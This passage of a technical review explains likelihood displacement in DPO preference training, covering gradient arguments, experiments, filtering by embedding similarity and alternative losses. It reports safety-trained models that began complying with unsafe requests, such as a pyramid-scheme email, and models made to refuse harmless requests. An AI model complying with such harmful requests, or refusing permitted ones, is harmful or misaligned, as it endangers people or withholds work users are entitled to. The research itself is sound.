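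Much of this apparent loss of control over the chosen response comes from measuring changes in probability rather than log-probability. When a response's probability is tiny, a fixed change in its log-probability is a tiny change in its probability, so the derivative with respect to probability becomes enormous. With respect to log-probabilities, DPO's gradients for the two responses remain exactly equal in size, and both shrink as the margin grows. Consistent with this, *3D-Properties* reports in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale for both responses. The imbalance that can lower the chosen response comes from how strongly the parameters affect each response, as in the example with lengths of 1 and 1.5.

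The experiments are informative even without the derivation. Yan and colleagues built a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were chosen, four were rejected and two never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses gained probability early on and then lost it over a long run, while the two unseen responses grew. The unseen responses started with a combined probability of only about 0.04, so the probability did not simply go to the responses that were most likely at the start. The network was trained on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, which is far from ordinary practice, but the result is a reason not to assume that squeezing always determines where the probability goes.

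Yan and colleagues then trained two versions of Baichuan2, a Chinese-English language model, on mathematics problems with different sources of responses. For the on-policy pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight answers by the model. The off-policy pairs used the dataset's solutions as chosen responses and answers from an older Qwen model as rejected ones. GPT-4 also graded the answers to test problems, and the table shows the share that received full marks.

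| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| on-policy | on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| off-policy | on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| on-policy | off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| off-policy | off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Fully on-policy data gave the best scores for both models and the slowest decline in the rejected log-probability. Both sets with off-policy rejected responses left the 13B model worse than before DPO, as an account based on penalising improbable text would predict. The 33B model did not follow this pattern, since fully off-policy data beat both mixtures. Besides starting probabilities, the four sets differ in response quality and in how sharply the two answers in a pair contrast. The 13B model's "on-policy" answers also actually came from the 33B model.

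## When does a falling chosen log-probability signal harm?

A chosen response can lose log-probability whether the model keeps giving good answers or starts giving bad ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named likelihood displacement and defined it at two levels. For a dataset, it occurs when training lowers the preference loss but the average log-probability of the chosen responses ends below its starting value. For a single pair, it occurs when the log-probability of that pair's chosen response ends below its starting value. The two definitions can give different results. If three chosen responses gain 5 units each and a fourth loses 40, the average falls by 6.25, so the dataset counts as displaced even though only one of its four pairs does.

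Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain the probability that the chosen response loses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those responses are as preferable as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. The chosen log-probability curve can look the same in both cases, because it tracks only the chosen response. For example, when a chosen refusal becomes less probable, the probability may move to a differently worded refusal or to the harmful instructions the user asked for.

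### One prompt and one-token answers

To see where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt and single-token answers, so they could read off the probability of every possible answer. Each prompt asked the model whether it would say one of 1,000 statements from the part of the Persona dataset about whether the ends justify the means. The researchers fine-tuned three models on one-word answers to all of these prompts, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. They did ten such runs for each combination of model and answers and discarded any in which the loss rose at some step, so unstable training does not explain the results.

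| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

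When the two answers were opposites, the probability moved to other spellings of the chosen answer that are separate tokens, such as lowercase "yes" or "Yes" with a leading space. When the two answers had similar meanings, some of the probability moved to answers that contradicted the chosen one.

The falls in the table run from a peak during training to a later low, not from the start of training to the end. The appendix of *Unintentional Unalignment* lists the tokens that had gained most after 5, 25 and 100 steps. It shows that in four of the six rows, the chosen token finished well above where it began. Gemma-2B's "No", for example, was up by 0.84 on average after 100 steps. By the before-and-after definition, these runs show no displacement.

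The clearest catastrophic case is OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" over "Never", but the harm was temporary. After 5 steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability on average and was among the top gainers in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept. After 25 steps, "no" and "No" with a space in front had together gained 0.99, which left about 0.01 at most for the chosen token "No". The chosen token's probability was therefore close to its lowest point when the model's answer had the right meaning. More of the probability had been on the wrong meaning earlier, when the curve looked less alarming.

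The same happened with other settings. When Razin and colleagues skipped fine-tuning, Gemma-2B's probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 in seven of ten runs after 5 steps, but by step 25 "No" had gained 0.94 in all ten. With IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin, OLMo-1B's "Yes" rose by 0.50 after 25 steps, and a form of "no" rose by 0.94 after 100. These runs show that a chosen response can lose probability without prior fine-tuning, a large dataset or long responses, which were the causes proposed in earlier work. They are weaker evidence that a finished model will say the opposite of what it was taught.

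### How an opposite meaning can gain

A language model turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. It also stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. A token's raw score is the inner product of these two vectors, so tokens whose unembeddings point in similar directions tend to get similar scores. Directions in this space often correspond to meanings.

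With one-token answers, DPO moves the hidden embedding along the chosen unembedding minus the rejected one. Write W_c and W_r for these two and W_z for the unembedding of any other token z. Razin and colleagues show that the log-probability of z then changes at a rate proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_c - W_r \rangle + \text{a constant shared by all other tokens}$$

If the chosen and rejected answers mean nearly the same thing, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including that meaning. This leaves the features that distinguish them, and a token with the opposite meaning can have those features to a large degree.

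For example, suppose unembeddings have two coordinates, the first for how negative an answer is and the second for how plain it is. "No" and "Never" are both negative, but "No" is much plainer, so "No" minus "Never" is (−0.4, 3), almost entirely plainness. "Yes" is also very plain. The table shows the effect of one small update when "No" starts as the most likely answer.

| Token | Unembedding | Starting probability | Push on the raw score | Rate of change of log-probability |
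|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | 0.60 | +2.7 | −0.2 |
| Never (rejected) | (2.4, −2) | 0.10 | −7.5 | −10.4 |
| Yes | (−2, 2) | 0.30 | +6.8 | +3.9 |

The update raises the score of "No", but raises the score of "Yes" more than twice as much. Because probabilities depend on relative scores, "No" becomes less probable, and the probability it loses goes to "Yes". The loss still falls because the margin between "No" and "Never" grows quickly.

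Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed and only the unembeddings are trained, training on a preference pair never lowers the probability of that pair's chosen token. They conclude that the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland derived with a fixed embedding, cannot by itself explain displacement.

In all six rows of the earlier table, the measured part of W_c − W_r at right angles to the chosen unembedding was longer than the part along it. The ratio was largest for Gemma-2B with "No" preferred over "Never", at 3.14 to 0.16. Yet fine-tuning rarely moved much of that model's probability to "Yes" or its variants, while it did so in every run of OLMo-1B, where the ratio was only 2.26 to 1.62. The geometry explains how tokens with the opposite meaning can gain probability, but this ratio does not predict when they will.

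### A model trained to refuse that refused less

The most worrying evidence comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues tried to make two moderately safe chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They took the 450 unsafe requests in the base part of SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and removed 15 that lacked suitable human-labelled answers. They trained on about 370 of the remaining prompts (85%) and tested on the other 65 or so.

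For each prompt, the model being trained wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a general-purpose reward model picked the better one. The data were thus on-policy, and nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness.

Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Most pairs therefore contrasted one refusal with another, much as "No" over "Never" contrasts two negative answers. Razin and colleagues ran one epoch of DPO with a beta of 0.1, then sampled new responses and had the judge model label them. On the training prompts, refusal rates changed as follows:

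| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO | Change in chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

Razin and colleagues report similar drops on the test prompts, so the damage extended beyond the requests used in training. One training prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had originally written two refusals, but after DPO it wrote the email. Gemma-2B-IT also went from refusing to complying when asked how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still uses this example to illustrate the problem.

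A developer watching the loss would have had no warning, since Razin and colleagues only used settings in which it ended lower than it began. They picked the largest learning rate that met this condition, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which was fifty times the rate in their one-prompt runs. With about 370 pairs and batches of 32, the run took only about a dozen updates. A lower rate might have done less damage, although they did not tune the rate to cause damage.

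Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on tied pairs of refusals and tied pairs without a refusal, and refusal rates fell both times. The first result directly supports their explanation, but the second is harder to interpret because the chosen response in those pairs was itself a harmful answer.

### Scoring pairs by their hidden embeddings

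If similar pairs cause displacement, a developer would like to find them before training. Razin and colleagues derived a measure for this, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. For each token of a response, take the hidden embedding from which the model predicts that token. Let C be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and R their sum over the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle C, R \rangle - \|C\|^2$$

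The score is high when the rejected response's embeddings point the same way as the chosen one's and are large enough to outweigh them. Gradient entanglement gives a condition of the same form for the chosen log-probability to fall, g_c · g_r > ‖g_c‖², with gradients in place of hidden embeddings. Embeddings take much less compute to obtain because they need only one forward pass per pair.

The score needs less computation because it approximates the exact expression, in which each inner product between two embeddings has its own coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions at those positions. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, and they set all of them to one. The score can therefore rank pairs, but a score of zero does not exactly separate chosen responses whose log-probability will rise from those whose log-probability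 will fall.

They tested the ranking on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with two datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. From each dataset they took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score. They trained a separate model on each subset for one epoch and measured how the average chosen log-probability changed on the same pairs. On UltraFeedback, the ranking by score perfectly matched the order of these changes for every model. The average chosen log-probability rose in the lowest-scoring subset, the change was less favourable in each higher-scoring subset, and the highest-scoring subset had a severe fall. The results on AlpacaFarm and with IPO were similar.

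Two simpler measures did not predict displacement in the same test. The first was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had linked to displacement. The second was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. When subsets were ranked by either measure, the chosen log-probability rose in almost all of them, and the few falls were small. Shared wording does strengthen the coupling in controlled cases, as the tweet-label experiment showed, but in ordinary datasets a count of matching characters or words evidently misses most of what causes displacement.

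#### The effect of length

The raw score also depends heavily on how long the responses are. Over 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to push the score up. Suppose every embedding has length one and any two have an inner product of 0.5, so that no pair is more similar than any other. The score still varies enormously:

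| Chosen tokens | Rejected tokens | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | +4,950 | −0.005 |
| 100 | 100 | −50 | −0.005 |
| 200 | 100 | −10,100 | −0.0025 |

Real examples follow this pattern. One of Gemma-2B's ten highest-scoring pairs had 268 tokens in the chosen response and 564 in the rejected one. One of Llama-3-8B's ten lowest-scoring pairs contrasted a 508-token recipe for crab bisque with a 16-token non-answer. So the low-scoring subsets contained long chosen responses, whose summed log-probabilities have more room to rise. Razin and colleagues did not include relative length among the measures they compared, so the perfect ranking does not show how much the embeddings add beyond a token count.

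For filtering, they switched to a length-normalised score, which replaces the sums C and R with averages over tokens. This removes most of the bias, as the last column of the table shows, but the 512-pair test used the original score.

#### The influence of other pairs

CHES is computed for each pair separately, so it doesn't capture how training on one pair affects another. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues work out when training on a second pair lowers the probability of the first pair's chosen token. This can happen when that token is the rejected answer in the second pair. It can also happen when the two pairs share no tokens, if the model already gives the second pair's chosen token a higher probability than its rejected token after the first prompt. Training on the second pair then makes its chosen token more likely after the first prompt too, which lowers the probability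 of the first pair's chosen token.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar effect in longer responses and calls it semantic spillover. Responses close in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, which is the benign pattern. When training combined many pairs, updates from one pair affected related responses in others and could lower a chosen response's log-probability. A fall in one example's curve therefore doesn't prove that something is wrong with that example.

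### Better refusals despite a falling curve

Razin and colleagues then tried three ways of preventing the loss of refusals. They added a supervised term to the DPO loss, which directly rewards a higher chosen log-probability. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. They also trained on "gold" pairs, in which human raters had labelled one response a refusal and the other not, with responses from a range of other models. All three prevented the drop in refusal rates, but they had very different effects on the curve:

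| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Chosen log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| With a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| Filtered by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the supervised term |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

The filtered runs are the most informative. With filtering, the log-probability of Gemma-2B-IT's chosen responses fell by 45.7 and the model refused more often. In a run where it fell by 59.2, refusals dropped steeply. A warning threshold of −40 would have flagged both runs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct the averages are further apart, but the harmful runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 22.1 across three repetitions. The direction of the curve was no better a guide to harm than its size, since the supervised term raised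 the chosen log-probability but improved refusals less than filtering did.

Training on the filtered data probably shifted the lost probability to other refusals. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower scores than pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers, so the filter favoured pairs with the relevant contrast, between refusing and answering harmfully. Training on such pairs can make a particular refusal less likely while making refusal in general more likely.

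This also suggests a simpler remedy. The judge model had already labelled every response, so a developer could have dropped the tied pairs without computing any embeddings. The comparison in the table did not include that option, nor a random selection of the same size. A random selection would have been useful because 5% of the training set is only about 18 pairs, less than one full batch, and a shorter run might do less damage. However, the large fall in log-probability shows that these models did change a lot. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rates fell again.

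### Displacement in other kinds of training

Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, because developers have used DPO successfully there. A request for a workout plan has many good answers, so probability that leaves one can easily move to another. They argue that almost any displacement is harmful in mathematics, where a problem has few correct answers. They regard earlier reports that DPO lowers scores on mathematics and reasoning tests as examples of this, though a lower score doesn't show that displacement was the cause.

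One safety experiment had nearly the opposite outcome to theirs. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) fine-tuned models from eight open families to follow instructions, then trained them on PKU-Safe-RLHF, a safety preference dataset. On Gemma-2, the model whose curve they plotted, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell markedly under DPO. Yet averaged across the models, DPO was among the best methods at resisting malicious requests, though it also made the models refuse more harmless requests and write worse answers.

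A developer who took the falling curve as a sign of lost refusals would have misdiagnosed these models, which refused too much. The studies' different starting models may explain part of the difference in results. Cherednichenko and Klypa began with base models that had learned only to follow instructions, whereas Razin and colleagues began with chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and so produced many pairs in which both responses were refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa attribute the harms partly to displacement, and their method, which keeps both likelihoods close to the reference model's, avoided them. But that method also changes how the loss weights each pair, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fall.

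*DPO-Shift* (2025) compares log-likelihoods on a test set before and after preference training and finds that they dropped dramatically for both chosen and rejected responses. The fall is therefore not limited to the training examples, but a held-out curve, like a training curve, cannot show whether the fall is harmful.

#### Filtering data for general instruction following

Razin and colleagues left open whether CHES filtering would help outside safety training. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried it on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* and found that it did not help. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to general requests. The benchmark's length-controlled version adjusts for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

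| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, selected by CHES | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, selected by CHES | 6.16% | 11.93% |

The model did worse as the filter removed more data. This would be expected if displacement on UltraFeedback is mostly benign, because the filter would then discard useful comparisons without preventing much harm. Scoring the 60,000 pairs also took about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, longer than the 40 minutes needed to train on all of them.

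The evidence has weaknesses. Pang and colleagues were comparing CHES with their own method. They also used baseline models released with *SimPO*, so the plain DPO model may have had different training settings from the filtered ones. And they did not measure refusals, so the result does not contradict the benefit Razin and colleagues found in safety training.

*ComPO* (2025) finds similar pairs with a measure based on log-likelihoods, which it describes as weaker than embedding similarity but easy to compute. Instead of discarding the pairs flagged as noisy, it trains on them with a different algorithm, and it reports higher length-controlled win rates and less displacement. Because the algorithm changes along with the selection, these gains provide little evidence of how well the log-likelihood measure identifies harmful pairs.

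#### Falls that belong to learning

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that a fall in chosen log-probability can be part of learning the preference. Chosen responses are often already among the most likely answers under the reference model. Learning to follow general instructions may require a wider range of styles and a balance between several goals. On this account, training shifts probability from the most likely answers to a larger set of answers, so the chosen responses become less likely as the model improves.

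This is a hypothesis about which preferences have that effect, but a developer can check its central prediction, which is that the model's predictions should become less concentrated if training has smoothed the distribution. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, the most likely tokens instead became much more likely as the probability of the chosen responses fell. Smoothing is therefore a poor explanation for those runs, though it may fit others in which the most likely tokens also lose probability.

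## Does preventing the fall make a better model?

If a falling chosen log-probability damages a model, a loss that prevents the fall should produce a better model. Researchers have proposed many such losses since 2024, usually as improvements on DPO, but the results also test whether the fall is harmful. They support that claim only if the chosen log-probability stays higher and the model's answers to new prompts improve. Even then, the improvement may have another cause, because a new loss also changes how hard training pushes the rejected response down and how far the model drifts from the reference model.

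### What the methods change

R_c and R_r are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and n_c is the number of tokens in the chosen response. The table gives each method's loss for one pair, and the ratio of the weight it puts on raising the chosen response's likelihood to the weight it puts on lowering the rejected one's.

| Method | Loss | Relative weight on the chosen response |
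|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(R_c - R_r)$ | 1 |
| Supervised term | $-\log\sigma(R_c - R_r) - \lambda\,\ell_\theta(y_c)/n_c$ | above 1, rising with the margin |
| DPO-Positive | $-\log\sigma\big(R_c - R_r - \beta\lambda\max(0,\ \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_c)-\ell_\theta(y_c))\big)$ | 1 + λ while the chosen response is below its reference value, otherwise 1 |
| DPO-Shift | $-\log\sigma(R_c - f R_r)$, with f between 0 and 1 | 1/f |
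| ACPO | $-\log\sigma(R_c - \alpha R_r)$, with α recomputed during training | 1/α |
| Reward calibration | as in DPO, with rescaled gradients | ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖ |

All of these methods are designed to keep the chosen curve level or rising while the rejected curve falls. In the earlier example, with gradient lengths of 1 and 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8, the chosen log-probability stops falling once the relative weight reaches 1.2, the lower edge of the disentanglement band. DPO-Shift reaches that weight with an f of 0.83, and reward calibration sets the weight to 1.5.

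The supervised term, also called a negative log-likelihood term, keeps raising the chosen response's likelihood after DPO's push has faded. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only after that likelihood has fallen. In the worked pair from the first section, the chosen response lost 10 units. With λ set to 1, the penalty cuts the margin inside the loss from 1.5 to 0.5 and raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.47, so training pushes the chosen response's likelihood back up.

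### Reasoning and the supervised term

Much of the early motivation came from mathematics, because correct and incorrect solutions can share most of their steps. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* lists four papers from 2024 and 2025 that reported worse reasoning after DPO. In one of them, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), Pang, Yuan and colleagues found the supervised term important for training on reasoning problems. Meta used such a term in the DPO stage of Llama 3 the same year.

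A supervised term on correct solutions does two jobs, however. It keeps the chosen log-probability up, and it teaches the model to write correct solutions. The second job can be worth a great deal without any displacement to repair, as Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, shows with Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
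|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO on the model's own solutions | 49.1% | 83.9% |

Imitation alone beat DPO on the small model and added almost nothing to the large one. A supervised term might therefore help a small model a lot simply because the model still has much to learn from the solutions.

Li also trained 20 variants, counting DPO itself, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five random seeds each. The variants included DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO, another loss meant to stop the chosen reward from declining. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO, which builds supervised fine-tuning into its loss, scored highest at 53.9%, but its p-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

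This is a fairer comparison than most because only the loss changed, but it is still a weak test of the diagnosis. A comparison with five seeds can miss a gain of several points, and Li compared accuracies without checking which variants had kept the chosen log-probability up. Li's table also describes DPO-Positive as a form of preference weighting, which is not how Pal and colleagues defined it, so the implementation may differ from theirs.

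### A steady chosen curve and a failing task

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports a case where the supervised term had its intended effect on the curve, but the model still got much worse at one task. Yuan trained a small part of Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using eight random seeds and log-probabilities averaged over tokens. Beta and the weight of the supervised term were both 0.5, which makes the relative weight on the chosen response 3 at the start of training and over 1,000 at a margin of 7.

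By the end, the chosen responses' log-probability was 0.05 per token above its starting value, and the rejected responses had lost 14.2 per token. The margin averaged about 7, and more than 96% of it came from the rejected side. Yuan then tested the model on three tasks with fixed answer formats, 160 questions each:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in the correct answer's log-probability, per token |
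|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.15 |
| Write a structured tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −1.04 |
| Pick one of five labels for a query | 93.75% | 63.59% | −1.47 |

The preference pairs contained long analytical answers and tool calls, but no labels. When the correct labels lost probability, the chosen curve stayed flat because it covers only the responses in the training set. At a margin of about 3, a fifth of the model's outputs on the labelling task were labels it had made up, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. This problem became less severe as the margin kept growing, so the margin didn't track the damage either.

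Yuan ran no control without the supervised term. Plain DPO might have done worse, or the term might have caused part of the loss by continuing to push the model towards long prose. The experiment does show that a model can lose 30 points while the likelihood curve for chosen responses stays level.

The margin also depended on numerical precision. It was about 7 on the compressed weights Yuan used for training, and about 3 when the same adapters ran on the uncompressed model.

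### DPO-Shift's trade-off

*DPO-Shift* makes a more direct test possible, because a developer can turn f down in small steps and watch both the curve and the model. Multiplying the rejected reward by f removes a share 1 − f of the push against the rejected response. If the two losses start from the same point with the same shared weight, a small step then changes the two quantities relative to DPO by

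$$\text{chosen log-probability: } (1-f)\,g_c\cdot g_r \qquad\quad \text{gap: } (1-f)\,\big(g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

When the gradients are aligned, the first expression is positive, so the chosen response does better than under DPO. The second is negative when the rejected gradient's squared length exceeds the inner product, so the margin grows more slowly. In the example with gradient lengths of 1 and 1.5, setting f to 0.8 raises the chosen response's rate of change from −0.2 to +0.04 and lowers the margin's from 0.85 to 0.64.

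The trade-off is common but not universal. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback's test set, the chosen response's likelihood was expected to rise in 71.4% of pairs, and the margin was expected to shrink in 81.7%. Setting f to 1.05 for all of UltraFeedback soon made Llama 3 8B produce unreadable text, although pairs with opposed gradients would in principle benefit from an f above 1.

The trained models followed the prediction. Lower values of f gave higher chosen log-probabilities on the test set and lower reward accuracy. *DPO-Shift* also reports scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10:

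| f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.6 | 6.17 | 6.33 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

The models with the highest chosen log-probabilities, those trained with an f of 0.5, did worst, which suggests that the fall isn't the main thing holding DPO back. Llama 3 scored about 0.2 points above DPO at 0.8 and 0.9 but below it at 0.95, which looks as much like noise as an optimum. For Qwen 2, no fixed value beat DPO, although raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 during training scored 7.04.

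*DPO-Shift* reports two further results in the method's favour, but neither is independent of the likelihood the method is designed to raise. The first is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. On held-out chosen responses it was 4.5 with an f of 0.95 and 19.0 with DPO, but it is calculated from the chosen log-probability itself. At the same setting, MT-Bench showed no gain for either model. The second is a win rate over DPO from a judge that was given the dataset's reference answer and told to consider how close each response came to it. Such a judge favours a method designed to stay near the recorded answers.

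### A case from vision-language models

ACPO adjusts the weight on the rejected response as training proceeds. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, set a target margin of 0.1 for every token in the two responses combined, then solve for the α that would make R_c − αR_r equal to it:

$$\alpha = \frac{R_c - 0.1\,(n_c + n_r)}{R_r}$$

In practice, α is limited to between 0.3 and 0.95. While the rejected reward is negative and the margin is below the target, the formula gives a value above 1, so α is capped at 0.95 and the loss matches DPO-Shift with that value. Once the margin passes the target, α shrinks and the push against the rejected response weakens.

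Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models, which take images and text, on about 320,000 proprietary pairs. They argue that displacement makes such models rely on language patterns instead of the image, which leads them to describe things that are not there. With the 14-billion-parameter model, DPO ended with a chosen reward of about +2 and a rejected reward of about −25. ACPO ended with about +10 and −20, a higher chosen reward and a slightly larger margin. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image, the starting model scored 88.48, DPO 86.89 and ACPO 89.22.

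DPO's chosen reward was still positive at the end of training, which means that the chosen responses were on average more probable than under the reference model. The curve had risen and then fallen part of the way back. By the before-and-after definition there was no displacement, so displacement can't explain the drop on POPE, even though the result at first seems to match what the diagnosis predicts.

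The other methods' scores do not track the curve either. IPO scored 88.71 although its rewards had barely moved. DPO-Shift scored 89.00 with roughly half of ACPO's gain in chosen reward. When Huang and colleagues fixed α at 1, the POPE score returned to DPO's 86.89. This shows that the asymmetry matters but not why, since α also controls how far the rejected responses fall.

### Reward calibration and broken baselines

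Reward calibration rescales the gradients without changing the data or the value of the loss. Chen, Wu and colleagues multiply the chosen gradient by a factor and divide the rejected gradient by the same factor, to put the ratio of the two weights at the geometric centre of the disentanglement band. For DPO, the factor is the square root of ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖, which they estimate from the output layer and smooth over steps. If the chosen gradient has length 1 and the rejected gradient has length 1.5, the factor is 1.22. The chosen response's rate then rises from −0.2 to +0.24, the rejected response's rate rises from −1.05 to −0.37, and the gap grows at 0.61 instead of 0.85.

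Across several losses and model sizes, calibrated runs more often kept the chosen log-probability steady while the rejected one fell. The average over standard benchmarks changed as follows for DPO:

| Model | DPO | DPO with reward calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.80 | 45.28 |

The gain for Mistral-7B is very large, but it is probably weak evidence about displacement. The uncalibrated DPO model scored 22.70% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test where guessing would give about 25%. A model trained with DDRO, a very different loss, got the same scores on three benchmarks: 22.70 on ARC, 11.66 on MMLU-Pro and 29.12 on BBH. Identical scores near the level of guessing suggest that both models, or their evaluations, failed in the same way. Yet the DPO model solved 37.6% of GSM8K problems, about as many as the models without this problem. Where the uncalibrated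 run was sound, calibration usually changed the average by less than half a point.

Results on Pythia-2.8B are better evidence. Chen, Wu and colleagues compared calibrated and uncalibrated models on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge. The calibrated model's win rate was 70.56% with DPO and 51.43% with DIL-BCE, a loss that already tended to preserve the likelihood of the chosen response. Calibration helped where that likelihood was falling and did little where it was not, as one would expect if the fall were harmful.

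However, calibration also weakens the pressure to lower the rejected response's likelihood. These runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, more than 300 times the rate used for Mistral-7B. DPO's updates may have been too large, in which case a lower learning rate could have brought a similar gain.

### Replacing the KL penalty

The remaining remedy changes the KL divergence penalty from which DPO is derived. The KL divergence is one of the f-divergences, a family of measures each defined by a function f of the ratio t, a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. For the KL divergence, f(t) = t log t. Choosing a different f changes the implicit reward from β log t to βf′(t), where f′ is the slope of f. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the derivation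 can work even if f is not convex, or bowl-shaped. Under mild conditions, the slope of f only has to go to minus infinity as t approaches zero.

They then ask which of these functions can cause displacement. A preference dataset usually holds two responses per prompt, and the DPO loss is equally consistent with a penalty that covers only those two. Under such a penalty, the best policy can lower the probability of both responses until its ratio to the original reaches the point where f is smallest, and move the freed probability to a response outside the data, if that response has at least as high a reward. The function t log t is smallest at 1/e, so both recorded responses keep at most 37% of their original probability. If f is smallest at 1 or above, this incentive disappears.

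The condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but Pipano and colleagues do not show that it is sufficient. A drop to 37% is only one unit of log-probability. The result is consistent with falls of 48 or 59 units, like those in the refusal experiment, but does not explain them.

Their own loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is smallest at exactly 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t_c}{t_c} - \beta\,\frac{\log t_r}{t_r}\right)$$

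Dividing by t makes a fall count for much more as it deepens. Pipano and colleagues expect this to pull a falling chosen response back towards its reference value. It also means that SquaredPO has little further effect on either response after a small change. If the chosen response stays where it was and the rejected one loses 5 units, the difference inside the loss is already 7.4 at their beta of 0.01. DPO would need a gap of 742 units to reach the same value.

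They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model:

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

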